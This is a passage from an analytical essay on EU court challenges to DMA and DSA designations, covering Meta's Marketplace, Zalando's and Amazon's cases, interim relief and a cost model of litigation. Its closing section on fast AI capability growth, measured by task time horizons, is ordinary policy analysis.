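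This duty partly makes up for the one-sidedness of a rebuttal. The company chooses the evidence and has no reason to include anything that hurts its case, while its rivals may not know what it has argued. But rivals that provide little information when the Commission asks, as Opera did, will find it hard to argue later that the Commission should have investigated further.

### Why Apple could not sue over a win

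Apple's rebuttal for iMessage succeeded, but Apple still went to court over the Commission's reasoning. The Commission had classified iMessage as a "number-independent interpersonal communications service", roughly a messaging service that doesn't rely on telephone numbers. Apple argued that iMessage did not belong in this category. It contested the classification in the decisions opening and closing the investigation, and in the decision designating Apple for other services.

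The General Court found all of these challenges inadmissible in *Apple Inc. v European Commission* on 8 July 2026. A company can ask for annulment only of a measure that has binding legal effects and changes its legal position. The DMA's duties apply to a service in one of the law's categories only once the Commission lists that service in a designation decision, and the Commission had not listed iMessage.

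Apple feared that the classification would be used against it later, for instance if a rival asked the Commission to designate iMessage. The court said that the Commission would then have to make a new assessment of the service. It also held that the Commission's view does not bind national telecoms regulators, who apply a separate law with the same definition. Apple said that the classification had already influenced those regulators. That may well be true in practice, but the court considered only legal effects.

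The rule spares courts from deciding disputes that may never matter. But a company can win and still be left with a finding it considers wrong, which no court will examine until the company is designated.

### How Meta got Marketplace annulled

Meta is the only company so far to have had a DMA designation annulled. The Commission had designated Marketplace as an online intermediation service, a category limited to services that let businesses offer goods or services to consumers. Meta had been restricting business use of Marketplace since January 2023.

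Meta had no official record of which sellers were businesses, so the Commission used a substitute based on Meta's internal concept of a "power seller", a user with at least 28 listings in one month, at least 80% of them in the same category. By that measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users each year from 2020 to 2022, ten times the threshold. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after its notification, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in a category, and to five for vehicles, car parts or property, which meant nobody could qualify as a power seller any longer.

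Meta told the Commission on 3 August that the limits were in place. In its designation decision of 5 September, the Commission still called them "future limitations" and said only that some users within the limits could be businesses, depending on the circumstances. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court found two errors in this assessment.

The Commission decided what kind of service Marketplace was by looking at the past financial years over which the DMA counts users. The court held that it should have used the facts on the day of the decision. The Commission conceded at the hearing that the changes in 2023 were relevant.

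The Commission had also failed to give adequate reasons. It had chosen the power-seller measure itself, so it had to explain why Marketplace still had business users when no users qualified under that measure. In court, the Commission argued that a trader could still post 240 listings a year in one category, or sell many items through a single listing. These are sensible points, but the decision didn't contain them, and the court did not let the Commission add them afterwards. Companies face a similar restriction, as they mostly cannot add to their rebuttals in court.

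The court annulled Marketplace's designation without examining Meta's rebuttal, so this was not a successful rebuttal. The court rejected the Commission's method of counting business users because of Meta's limits on listings, but the judgment does not establish that Marketplace had no business users. A furniture dealer, for example, could still have listed 20 sofas a month.

### Removal before annulment

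The Commission removed Marketplace from Meta's designation on 23 April 2025, more than a year before the judgment of 3 June 2026, after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Marketplace was the first service to leave the DMA this way. Meta had introduced further restrictions in December 2023 and January 2024. On 5 March 2024, two days before the duties for Marketplace began, it asked the Commission to end the designation.

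The Commission used its power to reconsider a designation when the facts have changed substantially. One year below the threshold was enough to end the designation, although the presumption of an entrenched position requires three years above it. The Commission did not decide whether Marketplace was still an online intermediation service or examine Meta's further argument that the service was too small to be an important gateway.

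Meta continued its lawsuit because removal ends a designation only from that day onwards, whereas annulment cancels it from the beginning. Meta had been subject to the duties for Marketplace from March 2024 until April 2025, and an annulment might help it claim damages for that period. A Commission spokesperson nevertheless called the judgment's impact "limited", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026).

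### Why Messenger stayed

Meta argued that Messenger was only Facebook's chat function. The court pointed to Messenger's separate mobile app, which people must open to read or send messages, and to evidence that Meta had presented Messenger as a service in its own right. One survey found that Messenger was the second most widely used communication app, after WhatsApp, in the countries it covered.

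Meta also objected that the Commission had estimated Messenger's business users from a single week in 2020, but Meta had supplied those data and offered no better estimate. A company has to count its own users, so it gains little from pointing out weaknesses in its own figures.

Finally, Meta argued that the Commission had accepted similar arguments for Samsung's browser and iMessage, and had not designated Gmail and Outlook despite their millions of users. The court replied that the Commission assesses each case individually and that Meta had not shown these services to be in a comparable situation. The cases in the table are therefore of limited use as precedent. A company relying on one would have to show that its service operates in similar circumstances, which is hard when the other company's data is confidential.

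The court also held that the Commission has discretion over whether to open a market investigation. Advocate General Biondi took the opposite view four months later in the ByteDance appeal. His reading would not have changed the outcome for Messenger, because the court considered Meta's arguments too weak in any case.

### MetLife and the American approach

Numerical thresholds play a smaller role in American law. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of financial regulators. It can put an insurer or other non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten US financial stability.

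Under its 2012 guidance, the council first screened companies by size. It opened an assessment if a company had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. Meeting these thresholds created no presumption in favor of designation, so the council had to show why a company should be designated.

The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation because the council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and had ignored the costs of regulation. The guidance called for assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It then added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without properly estimating what they would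 lose or whether those losses would damage the economy.

The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on these points. In 2019 the council changed its guidance to require an assessment of the likelihood of distress and the costs of designation, but it removed both requirements in 2023. An authority that loses for breaking its own guidance can rewrite the guidance, so that part of MetLife's victory was easy to undo. The ruling on costs is harder to undo because the judge based it on the statute.

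### What the winning cases have in common

Where the reasons are public, successful DMA rebuttals have mostly relied on the argument that a service was small compared with its rivals. This worked for Edge. The Commission gave similar reasons for not designating Apple Maps, which had relatively low usage in the EU, and Apple Ads, which had very limited scale in online advertising (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). TikTok and Messenger were too large for this argument to be convincing.

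Gmail's successful rebuttal is harder to explain, since it is one of the largest email services. The difference may be that a business can email Gmail users from any provider, but needs an account on Messenger or TikTok to reach people there. If so, a large service can also avoid designation when businesses can reach its users without going through the company that runs it.

Meta and MetLife won in court on different grounds, but both judgments found that the authority had not justified its decision. Neither found that the company fell outside the category the law was meant to cover, and in principle each authority could decide again with better reasons. The Commission also made mistakes in ByteDance's case, but the court found enough other reasons to uphold the designation. For Meta's Marketplace, the Commission's decision contained no other adequate explanation of why the service still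 had business users.

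## Zalando and Amazon against very large platform designation

The Digital Services Act has no rebuttal clause, so a company facing designation as a very large online platform has to dispute its user count or challenge the law. The Commission designated the online shops Zalando and Amazon Store on 25 April 2023. Zalando mainly disputed its user count, while Amazon accepted its count and challenged the law. The General Court dismissed Zalando's case on 3 September 2025 and Amazon's on 19 November 2025.

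### A shop that is only partly a platform

Zalando, a Berlin company, sells fashion and beauty products directly and also lets outside sellers offer theirs through its "Partner Programme". The DSA treats a service as an online platform only if it stores information from its users and spreads it to the public. Zalando does this with outside sellers' product descriptions and photos, but the descriptions of goods it sells itself don't come from users. The DSA therefore doesn't cover Zalando's own retail business, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

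Platforms had to publish their user numbers by mid-February 2023, and Zalando published two figures. The first was about 83.3 million monthly users for the whole site. The second was an estimate for the Partner Programme. Pinsent Masons' *EU retailers get online platforms regulation clarification* explains that Zalando had no direct count for the programme, so it multiplied the total by the programme's 37% share of sales. This gave 30.8 million, about two thirds of the threshold, but the Commission used the figure for the whole site.

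Zalando also argued that even the Partner Programme was not a platform, because it checks and edits what the sellers send. The Court of Justice had held in 2011, under an older e-commerce law, that a company with an active role in handling its customers' content could not count as a mere intermediary. The General Court refused to apply that reasoning to the DSA. Zalando's edits may add its own information, but at least some still comes from the sellers.

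### Why sales were a poor measure of users

The court held that an active user is anyone "exposed" to information from an outside seller, for example by seeing a product's name or photo, even if they buy nothing. Someone who buys Zalando's own shoes may have looked at ten pairs from other sellers first, so estimating active users from those sellers' share of sales would leave that person out.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 37% of the products on the site come from outside sellers and that visitors look at products at random. A visitor who looks at two products then has a 60% chance of seeing at least one from an outside seller (1 − 0.63²), which would mean about 50 million exposed users. With five products per visitor, the chance is 90% and the total is 75 million. Real visitors don't browse at random, and some look only at brands that Zalando sells itself, so the true number could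 be lower. But Zalando's 30.8 million would be about right only if most visitors looked at a single product or kept almost entirely to one kind of seller.

Zalando could not say how many people had seen offers from outside sellers, so the court allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million as exposed to them. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site had one page for both, with the same text and pictures. Customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size.

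### Is it fair to count everyone?

Under this rule, a company that cannot tell which users count toward the threshold must include them all. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* describes the same approach to duplicates and bots, under which a company that cannot identify them reliably is "effectively required to overestimate". Zalando was allowed to count only exposed users if it had a reliable way to do so.

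It is reasonable to put this burden on the company because Zalando designs its own site and holds the data, while the Commission cannot see which pages people opened. If mixed data led to the lower figure, companies would gain by keeping poor records or by merging their own offers with those of outside sellers.

But the rule is all or nothing, so Zalando's count went from 31 million to 83 million, although the true number was probably in between. Zalando states on its website that 27 million customers a month are "directly exposed" to partners' products, but doesn't explain how it counted them or what "directly" means. The rule is also in tension with privacy. Companies don't have to process more personal data to improve their counts, but a shop that chooses not to may have to report a higher number than one that has the same customers and tracks them more.

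The rule seems fair if the company could have separated its data at a reasonable cost and knew early enough that it would have to. Zalando probably could have recorded which pages showed partners' products. But it had little warning, because the DSA dates from October 2022 and the first figures were due four months later. There was also no official counting method. Better records could still help Zalando, because the DSA ends a designation after a full year below the threshold.

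A less blunt rule would accept a company's estimate based on a sample of visits if the top of the margin of error was below 45 million. This would matter for an AI treaty too, because many data centres run AI training alongside other work. Under the Zalando rule, a state that could not separate the two would have all its computing power counted, even if it could not do so because some of the other work was secret.

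### Counting without an official method

Zalando complained that the law was too vague to apply. The DSA allows the Commission to set a method for counting users in a delegated act (general rules that supplement a law and that the European Parliament or the Council can block). The Commission had not adopted one, and companies were using their own methods. Many counted only people who stayed on the site for a minimum time, which ranged from 3 to 45 seconds and was 10 seconds at Zalando.

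The court replied that legal certainty requires clear rules, but not rules that remove all doubt. The concept of an active user has to work for social networks as well as shops, so companies may choose their own counting method as long as it is reliable and does not undercount users. The DMA's much more detailed counting rules did not help Zalando's case, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). The court suggested that some of the differences Zalando complained about came from other companies failing to follow the DSA, not from a defect in the law.

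Under the judgment, a company counting its users cannot leave out people it knows saw the content merely because they have no account, refused cookies, used the mobile app or live where it doesn't deliver. It also cannot assume that a visitor who has been inactive for half an hour is a bot.

Zalando's complaint about unequal treatment has some force. A threshold treats companies equally only if they count users in the same way, and a platform with close to 45 million users could fall on either side depending on whether it sets the minimum visit at 3 seconds or 45 seconds. But the counting method could hardly have decided Zalando's case, since Zalando chose its own minimum time and still had 83 million users. A&L Goodbody expects the judgment to reduce the pressure on the Commission to adopt a common method.

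### When the counting method must be a general rule

A week later, the same court annulled the Commission decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees, because the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on how to count users. Very large platforms and search engines pay this fee each year to fund their own supervision. For 2023, the Commission had charged Meta for Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok for its video service. Both companies challenged how it had calculated the amounts.

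The Commission had to divide the overall cost among the designated services, partly according to their user numbers. It relied on estimates from two outside data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission applied one method to every service but set it out in an annex to the individual fee decision.

The court held that the method was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*. It therefore belonged in a delegated act rather than an implementing decision, which applies existing rules to a particular company. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could adopt a new delegated act or add the method to its existing one on supervisory fees.

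This differs from the Zalando judgment because the two cases concern different tasks. For designation, the DSA requires each company to count its own users and lets the Commission decide whether to set a common method. For the fee, the Commission did the counting itself, and the DSA requires it to set out the fee methodology in a delegated act. A general rule also makes more sense for the fee because the services share the total cost, so if the Commission counts too few users for one service, others may have to pay more.

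The victory was narrow. The court found no error in the duty to pay and kept the fee decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The Commission called this a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Companies would see the method before the Commission used it, and Parliament and the Council could object, but the method itself could stay the same.

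Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court also left open whether it was fair for the Commission to rely on outside data. Mason Hayes & Curran interpret the judgments as holding that "active user" has one meaning throughout the DSA but that the Commission may use different sources for different purposes. A platform could then have very different user numbers for its designation and its fee.

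### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon published a user count above 45 million in February 2023 and did not dispute it when the Commission asked for comments. In court, it challenged the legality of Article 33(1) of the DSA, which sets the threshold and subjects platforms above it to stricter duties.

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court first considered whether Amazon could make this argument. A company challenging an individual decision may also challenge the general rule behind it, even after the deadline for challenging that rule directly has passed. The Commission and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, objected that Amazon was really complaining about the duties, which were not the legal basis for the designation. The court rejected this objection because the designation applied Article 33(1) and would be unlawful if that provision was unlawful.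 Amazon could therefore rely on the duties to argue that the provision was unlawful.

A very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its service and may have to change the service's design to reduce them. It must pay for an independent audit, set up a compliance department, publish reports and pay the supervisory fee. It must also offer a version of each recommender system (the software that chooses what to show people) that doesn't use profiling, keep a public repository of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Amazon claimed that these duties infringed five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

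### Do marketplaces pose systemic risks?

Amazon's main argument concerned the freedom to conduct a business. The court accepted that the duties interfere with this freedom because they can be expensive, affect how a company organises its work and require complex technical changes. Such interference is lawful if it is provided for in legislation, leaves the essence of the freedom intact and is proportionate, and only proportionality was in dispute.

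The court reviewed proportionality lightly. The EU legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments, and a court can overturn such a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The court applied this standard because the DSA protects consumers, and earlier judgments had recognised such discretion in consumer protection.

Amazon argued that the duties target systemic risks, which marketplaces do not pose because one online shop's failure does not spread to others the way a bank's can. The court answered that "systemic" in the DSA refers to risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that a single marketplace can pose such a risk.

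Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, warns against reading too much into this. He compared the DSA with financial regulation in an earlier paper, and he accepts that a systemic risk under the DSA doesn't have to spread from one company to another. But he sees the same approach in both fields, where the law singles out the largest companies, requires them to prevent harm, and gives the authorities wide discretion. He adds that the court did not decide whether the DSA's list of systemic risks is complete.

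Amazon next argued that advertisements and comments on a marketplace are mostly about products, so they hardly threaten elections, public health or human dignity. The court cited Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, as a sign that people might otherwise post such content. That is fairly weak evidence of a serious risk, since a company can ban something that rarely happens. The court's point about dangerous products is stronger. Amazon admitted that illegal goods can appear on marketplaces, but thought they were more likely to appear on small ones, which have less of a reputation to protect. The court replied that a marketplace with more users gives more people the chance to buy such goods.

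The court concluded that the legislature had made no manifest error in finding that marketplaces of this size "may" pose systemic risks, which is a low bar. King and Van Standen (2025), in *Amazon v Commission*, expect that almost any service carrying third-party content will find it very hard to argue that it poses no such risk.

### Alternatives and costs

Amazon suggested less burdensome rules, such as leaving marketplaces out or opening the advertising repository only to researchers and authorities. The court held that the existence of a milder option doesn't make a measure manifestly inappropriate. It also thought these options would work less well. Consumer groups and journalists also use the repository, for example to check whether companies aim unsuitable advertisements at children.

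Amazon offered little evidence of what the duties would cost. Neither Amazon nor bevh, the German trade association supporting it, estimated the cost of changing Amazon's computer systems. Amazon argued that the advertisement repository would help competitors copy successful advertisements, but part of its evidence was an economic study from 1953, and the repository does not include sales results. The court added that consumer protection can justify even substantial costs for some companies, but without figures it did not have to decide how high those costs could be.

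### Equal treatment

Equal treatment means a law must not treat similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason. Where the legislature has broad discretion, a distinction is unlawful only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. Amazon made five comparisons.

| Compared with | Amazon's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks and search engines | They pose risks that marketplaces do not, so the law should not treat them alike | Large marketplaces can pose many of the same risks |
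| Cloud and web-hosting services | Marketplaces should be exempt like these services as far as spreading information is concerned | The exemption applies where spreading information to the public is a minor feature, and Amazon did not claim that this was true of marketplaces |
| Smaller marketplaces | Illegal products are more common there | A larger marketplace can expose more people, and effective checks in the past do not rule out future failures |
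| Platforms in one country | They can reach much of a country's population and still stay below the threshold | They are less likely to pose a risk at EU level |
| Retailers selling only their own goods | They also sell to consumers online | They know what they publish, whereas Amazon Store carries information from several million sellers and is not liable for illegal content it does not know about |

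The argument about single countries is probably Amazon's best. A platform used by everyone in Portugal would have far fewer than 45 million users, yet it could greatly influence a Portuguese election. The court's answer works only because the DSA measures risk across the whole EU. But Amazon's argument shows that the threshold misses some dangerous platforms, which is a reason to designate them too and hardly a reason to exempt Amazon.

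### Property, expression and confidentiality

The court quickly rejected Amazon's property claim. The duties create administrative work but don't take the platform away from its owner, and Amazon gave no reasons for saying they interfered with its property. The court said that any interference would be justified in the same way as the interference with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business.

Amazon argued that the duty to offer recommendations without profiling infringed its freedom of expression. The court accepted that the duty limits how Amazon can present products to customers who choose that option. However, Amazon can still offer recommendations based on profiling, and customers can switch back to them. The legislature was entitled to decide that consumers should have the choice.

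The court applied a stricter test to **confidentiality**, which the Charter protects as part of private life. The advertising repository and researchers' access to data had to be limited to what was strictly necessary, with no equally effective but less intrusive option. Amazon lost on this point too, because advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue and researchers must show that they can keep confidential data secure before they receive any. Its proposal to close the repository to the public would have protected consumers less well, and it suggested no alternative to researchers' access. The court's light review elsewhere therefore does not fully explain why Amazon lost.

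### What the missing rebuttal clause changes

Without a rebuttal clause, a company with evidence that its platform is safe can only argue in court that the legislature should not have written the rule that way. This is much harder than a rebuttal, because Amazon had to show that the legislature was manifestly wrong to think that large marketplaces in general may pose a systemic risk, rather than that Amazon Store posed none. Even a very safe marketplace would lose that argument if other marketplaces could be dangerous, or if it could become dangerous itself.

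This excludes evidence such as Zalando's record of user notices. Between 25 August and 30 September 2023, users sent 414 notices about partners' products to Zalando, which had 1.8 million items on sale. It had to remove content in only two cases. These figures come from the company, cover five weeks, and leave out problems that nobody reported, but they would still have been a reasonable start to a rebuttal.

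Amazon and bevh told the court that the legislature could have used a presumption like the DMA's, or criteria based on a platform's actual effects. The Commission had considered such criteria when drafting the DSA, but thought that case-by-case assessment would create uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Neither Amazon nor bevh denied that case-by-case assessment would take longer and cost more, and the court considered that sufficient to reject their argument.

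Amazon replied that only a few platforms are large enough to be designated, so the extra work would be manageable. Experience with the DMA supports this. The Commission decided most of the rebuttals there without a market investigation, so a rebuttal clause in the DSA would probably not have overwhelmed it. But the court only had to decide whether omitting the clause was manifestly inappropriate, and a wish to save time and staff was enough to show that it wasn't.

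A wrong designation may also do less harm under the DSA because some of the duties adjust to the risk. A platform that finds few risks in its assessment should have to do little to reduce them. The audit, the advertising repository and the fee apply whatever the risk, so the case for a rebuttal clause is strongest for them. The legislature could have allowed low-risk platforms to contest only those duties.

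### The appeals

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It raised six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed users had seen partners' products and reversed the burden of proof (MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026)). The appeal was still pending in March 2026, when it was on the agenda of a meeting of EU governments' representatives (Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2026)).

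Zalando's ground of appeal on the burden of proof could have the widest effect. The DMA expressly makes the company prove its rebuttal, but the DSA doesn't say who must prove that a visitor saw a third party's offer. If Zalando wins on this point, the Commission may have to show that at least 45 million people saw such offers. It could try to do this by estimating how many products people view, but it would need data from the company.

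Amazon had until about the end of January 2026 to appeal. At the end of December, Pingen (2025), in *GC*, described an appeal as possible but did not report one. If Amazon let the deadline pass, the judgment is final.

According to King and Van Standen, WebGroup, Technius (which runs Stripchat) and Aylo Freesites (which runs Pornhub) also had challenges pending in November 2025. All three object mainly to the advertising repository, in part because it could expose the identities of people who advertise on their sites. Technius and Aylo also dispute how the Commission counted their users. King and Van Standen think that even if the court finds a legal error in the count, it may keep the designations in force while the Commission corrects the error, as the court did with the supervisory fees.

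## Whether duties apply while the dispute runs

A company that challenges its designation in an EU court must normally comply with the stricter duties while it waits for a judgment. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a court action does not automatically suspend the decision it challenges. According to the *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024), issued in ByteDance's case, this is because EU law presumes that acts of the EU institutions are lawful.

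The company can still ask for interim measures, but judges grant them only exceptionally. There are three conditions:

1. **A prima facie case.** At least one of the company's arguments must look serious enough to need a full examination.
2. **Urgency.** The company must show that it will probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
3. **The balance of interests.** The company's interest in a suspension must outweigh the interest in applying the decision immediately.

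The judge can consider the conditions for suspension in any order and must refuse the request if the company fails to meet one of them. Even without a suspension, the company has some time to prepare, because the duties begin six months after designation under the DMA and four months after designation under the DSA.

### ByteDance's application

ByteDance applied for interim measures on 20 November 2023, four days after it sued. It sought to suspend the designation only in part. It wanted the DMA's main duties not to apply to any new features and products or, failing that, to be exempt from the limits on combining TikTok users' data with data from other services. It also objected to giving the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users, and to publishing an overview of that description.

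The President of the General Court refused ByteDance's request for interim relief on 9 February 2024, without a hearing. He looked only at urgency and found that ByteDance had not shown it.

ByteDance feared that describing its profiling would reveal its commercial strategy to competitors. But the full description goes only to the Commission and the EU's data protection board, whose staff must keep it secret. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out business secrets. It also had not specified what information was confidential or explained why a competitor would value it.

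ByteDance's argument about data concerned its plans to enter another market, whose details the court kept confidential. It called the potential harm "existential". The President replied that the DMA allows a company to combine data if users consent, and that ByteDance had no evidence that most would refuse.

He also considered the harm financial, which EU courts rarely treat as irreparable because a company that wins can sue for damages. The exceptions are losses that threaten the company's survival, substantially damage its market share or cannot be quantified. ByteDance argued that its loss could not be quantified, but it had also submitted an estimate of that loss. It also had not used Article 9 of the DMA, under which a company can ask the Commission to suspend a duty that endangers the viability of its EU business.

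ByteDance lost largely because its evidence was weak, so the order doesn't rule out a gatekeeper obtaining a suspension. A company with detailed accounts and a specific secret to protect would have a better chance, as Amazon's application under the DSA had shown a few months earlier.

### Amazon's suspension and its reversal

On 6 July 2023, the day after it sued, Amazon asked the court to suspend its duties to offer recommendations without profiling and to keep a public repository of advertisements. On 28 July the court suspended the designation until it could rule on the request.

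In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the President of the EU General Court refused on 27 September to suspend the duty on recommendations. Customers would decide whether to turn profiling off, and Amazon could explain what they would lose. Amazon claimed that nobody could quantify the damage, but it had estimated it at between $500 million and $3.8 billion. It did not claim that a loss of this size would threaten its survival.

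The repository was different because it would show competitors how long each advertising campaign ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. A later annulment could not undo this disclosure, because "that knowledge cannot be taken back". The President therefore suspended the duty to publish the repository. Amazon still had to compile it, so it could publish quickly if it lost.

The Commission appealed, complaining among other things that the President had not let it answer a long submission from Amazon on confidentiality. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice of the EU set the suspension aside on 27 March and decided the matter himself.

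He agreed with much of Amazon's case. Its argument against the repository was serious enough for a full examination, and publication would probably cause irreparable harm. Nobody could find out who had read the information or what each reader had done with it, so nobody could calculate the damages. But he decided that the balance of interests favoured the Commission, for several reasons:

- Winning would still be worth something to Amazon. The repository needs constant updating, so after an annulment Amazon could take it down and keep its new campaigns secret.
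- The harm would not endanger Amazon's existence or long-term development. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and it had not shown that it would permanently lose market share.
- A suspension could delay the DSA's protections for years, although the legislature had wanted the largest platforms to comply before everyone else.
- Other very large platforms would still have to publish their repositories, so a suspension would give Amazon an advantage over them.

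The General Court's President had described the suspension as merely preserving the status quo "for a limited period". The Vice-President's last point is a good answer to this, because Amazon's competitors were already subject to the duty. His reasoning about harm to the public is less convincing. He admitted that the Commission had not claimed that a suspension would permanently prevent the DSA from achieving its aims. Amazon lost even though its harm was permanent and the harm to the public was only a delay. This is defensible when the permanent harm affects a small part of a very large business, but it means a company can prove irreparable harm and still have to comply.

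Amazon asked for 28 days to prepare the repository. The Vice-President also rejected this request, because Amazon had not made it in its original application.

Without the suspension, the duty to publish would have begun in late August 2023, so Amazon avoided it for about seven months. Amazon lost its main case in November 2025. If the suspension had lasted until then, it would have avoided the duty for about 27 months despite losing.

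### How long the main case takes

The harm from a wrong decision on interim measures depends on how long the main case takes. The filing dates below for Apple, Meta and Opera come from notices in the Official Journal of the European Union, respectively *Case T-1080/23* (2024), *Case T-1078/23* (2024) and *Case T-357/24* (2024). Zalando's comes from Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, and ByteDance's and Amazon's come from the two orders.

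| Company | Action filed | General Court's judgment | Months | Duties in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 16 November 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 8 | Applied from March 2024 |
| Opera | 11 July 2024 | 2 September 2026 | 26 | None for Microsoft's Edge |
| Zalando | 27 June 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 26 | Applied from late August 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 July 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 28.5 | Applied, but no duty to publish the repository until March 2024 |
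| Meta | 15 November 2023 | 3 June 2026 | 30.5 | Applied from March 2024; for Marketplace, until April 2025 |
| Apple | 16 November 2023 | 8 July 2026 | 32 | Applied from March 2024 |

ByteDance's case was much faster because it went through an expedited procedure, which ByteDance requested on the day it sued. It withdrew some of its arguments in exchange, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024). A company that must comply while it waits has a good reason to want a quick judgment. If its duties had been suspended, ByteDance would have had much less reason to give up arguments for speed.

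The two applications for interim measures each took about 12 weeks. That is fast compared with the main cases, but it is most of the DSA's four-month preparation period, so Amazon needed a stopgap.

In Opera's case, the same rule worked in Microsoft's favour. The Commission had decided not to designate Edge, and Opera's lawsuit did not suspend that decision. Microsoft would have had no duties for Edge during those 26 months even if Opera had won.

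The table covers only the first court, and an appeal can take just as long. ByteDance's dispute had lasted almost 37 months by early December 2026 and was still before the Court of Justice.

### When a challenge pays

A simple model shows how suspensive effect changes the decision to sue. A challenge pays if

**pV + bT > c**

where p is the chance of winning, V is what winning is worth, b is the monthly benefit of escaping the duties, T is the number of months for which they are suspended, and c is the cost of the lawsuit.

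Suppose a company has a 10% chance of winning a lawsuit, a win is worth €10 million, the lawsuit costs €2 million, and each month without the duties saves €0.5 million. Without a suspension, the expected benefit of suing is 0.1 × €10 million = €1 million. This is less than the cost, so the company doesn't sue. If the lawsuit suspends the duties for 26 months, the company also saves 26 × €0.5 million = €13 million. The expected benefit is then €14 million, seven times the cost. The company would break even with a suspension of two months.

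The next table shows the expected profit or loss from suing, in millions of euros, for three chances of winning.

| Suspension | No chance of winning | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| 8 months | +2 | +3 | +7 |
| 26 months | +11 | +12 | +16 |

Only the company with a good case sues if there is no suspension, but all three sue if there is one, including the company that is certain to lose. Faster courts help discourage hopeless challenges, but in this example such a challenge is profitable even if the case lasts only eight months.

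In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) asks why a legal system should have appeals when it could spend the money on better first decisions. He answers that the losing party often knows whether the first decision was wrong. If parties appeal mainly against wrong decisions, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a fraction of the cases.

That mechanism works only if wrongly designated companies are more likely to sue than rightly designated ones. The first term of the formula, pV, creates this difference because a wrongly designated company has a better chance of winning. The second term, bT, weakens that difference because the savings from a suspension are the same whether or not the designation was correct. If those savings are large enough, every designated company sues. The court then learns nothing from a company's decision to sue,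 and it has to hear every case. *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* singles out Shavell's premise that parties bring only legitimate appeals, which would be very hard to believe under automatic suspension.

Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, argues that the right to appeal should depend on the initial chance of success. There should be no appeal when that chance is low, the court should decide whether to hear the case when it is in the middle range, and appellants should have a direct right to be heard only when it is high. An action for annulment before the General Court has no such filter, so the cost of suing has to discourage weak cases. This makes it more important that suing doesn't also delay the duties.

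Interim measures bring back some of the delay. In the example, the company with a 10% chance of winning should sue if it has more than about a 1 in 13 chance of a 26-month suspension, ignoring the cost of the extra application. Courts therefore have to either grant interim measures rarely or tie them closely to the strength of the case. The prima facie test is a weak measure of that strength because it requires only one argument that is not obviously bad. Amazon passed it twice and then lost on every point. Most unsuccessful applications fail on the other two conditions.

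Denying suspension has an important drawback that the model leaves out. V, the value of winning, shrinks while the court deliberates. By the time Meta won its case over Marketplace, the Commission had already removed the designation, and Desmarais and Hajdari (2026) called the ruling "largely procedural" in *EU court partially sides with Meta*. If winning is worth little by the time the judgment arrives, companies with good cases will stop suing too.

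### What delay means for AI

Social networks and online shops change fairly slowly, so a judgment after 26 months usually concerns a service that is still much the same. AI models develop much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human typically needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

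At that rate, the horizon grows about 4.7-fold (2^(8/3.6)) during a case as short as ByteDance's and about 150-fold (2^(26/3.6)) in 26 months. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which would rise to about three working weeks over the shorter period and about two working years over the longer one.

The second figure is much less certain than the first, because a small change in the growth rate makes a large difference over 26 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. But if growth returned to threefold a year, the rise over 26 months would be about 11-fold instead of 150-fold.

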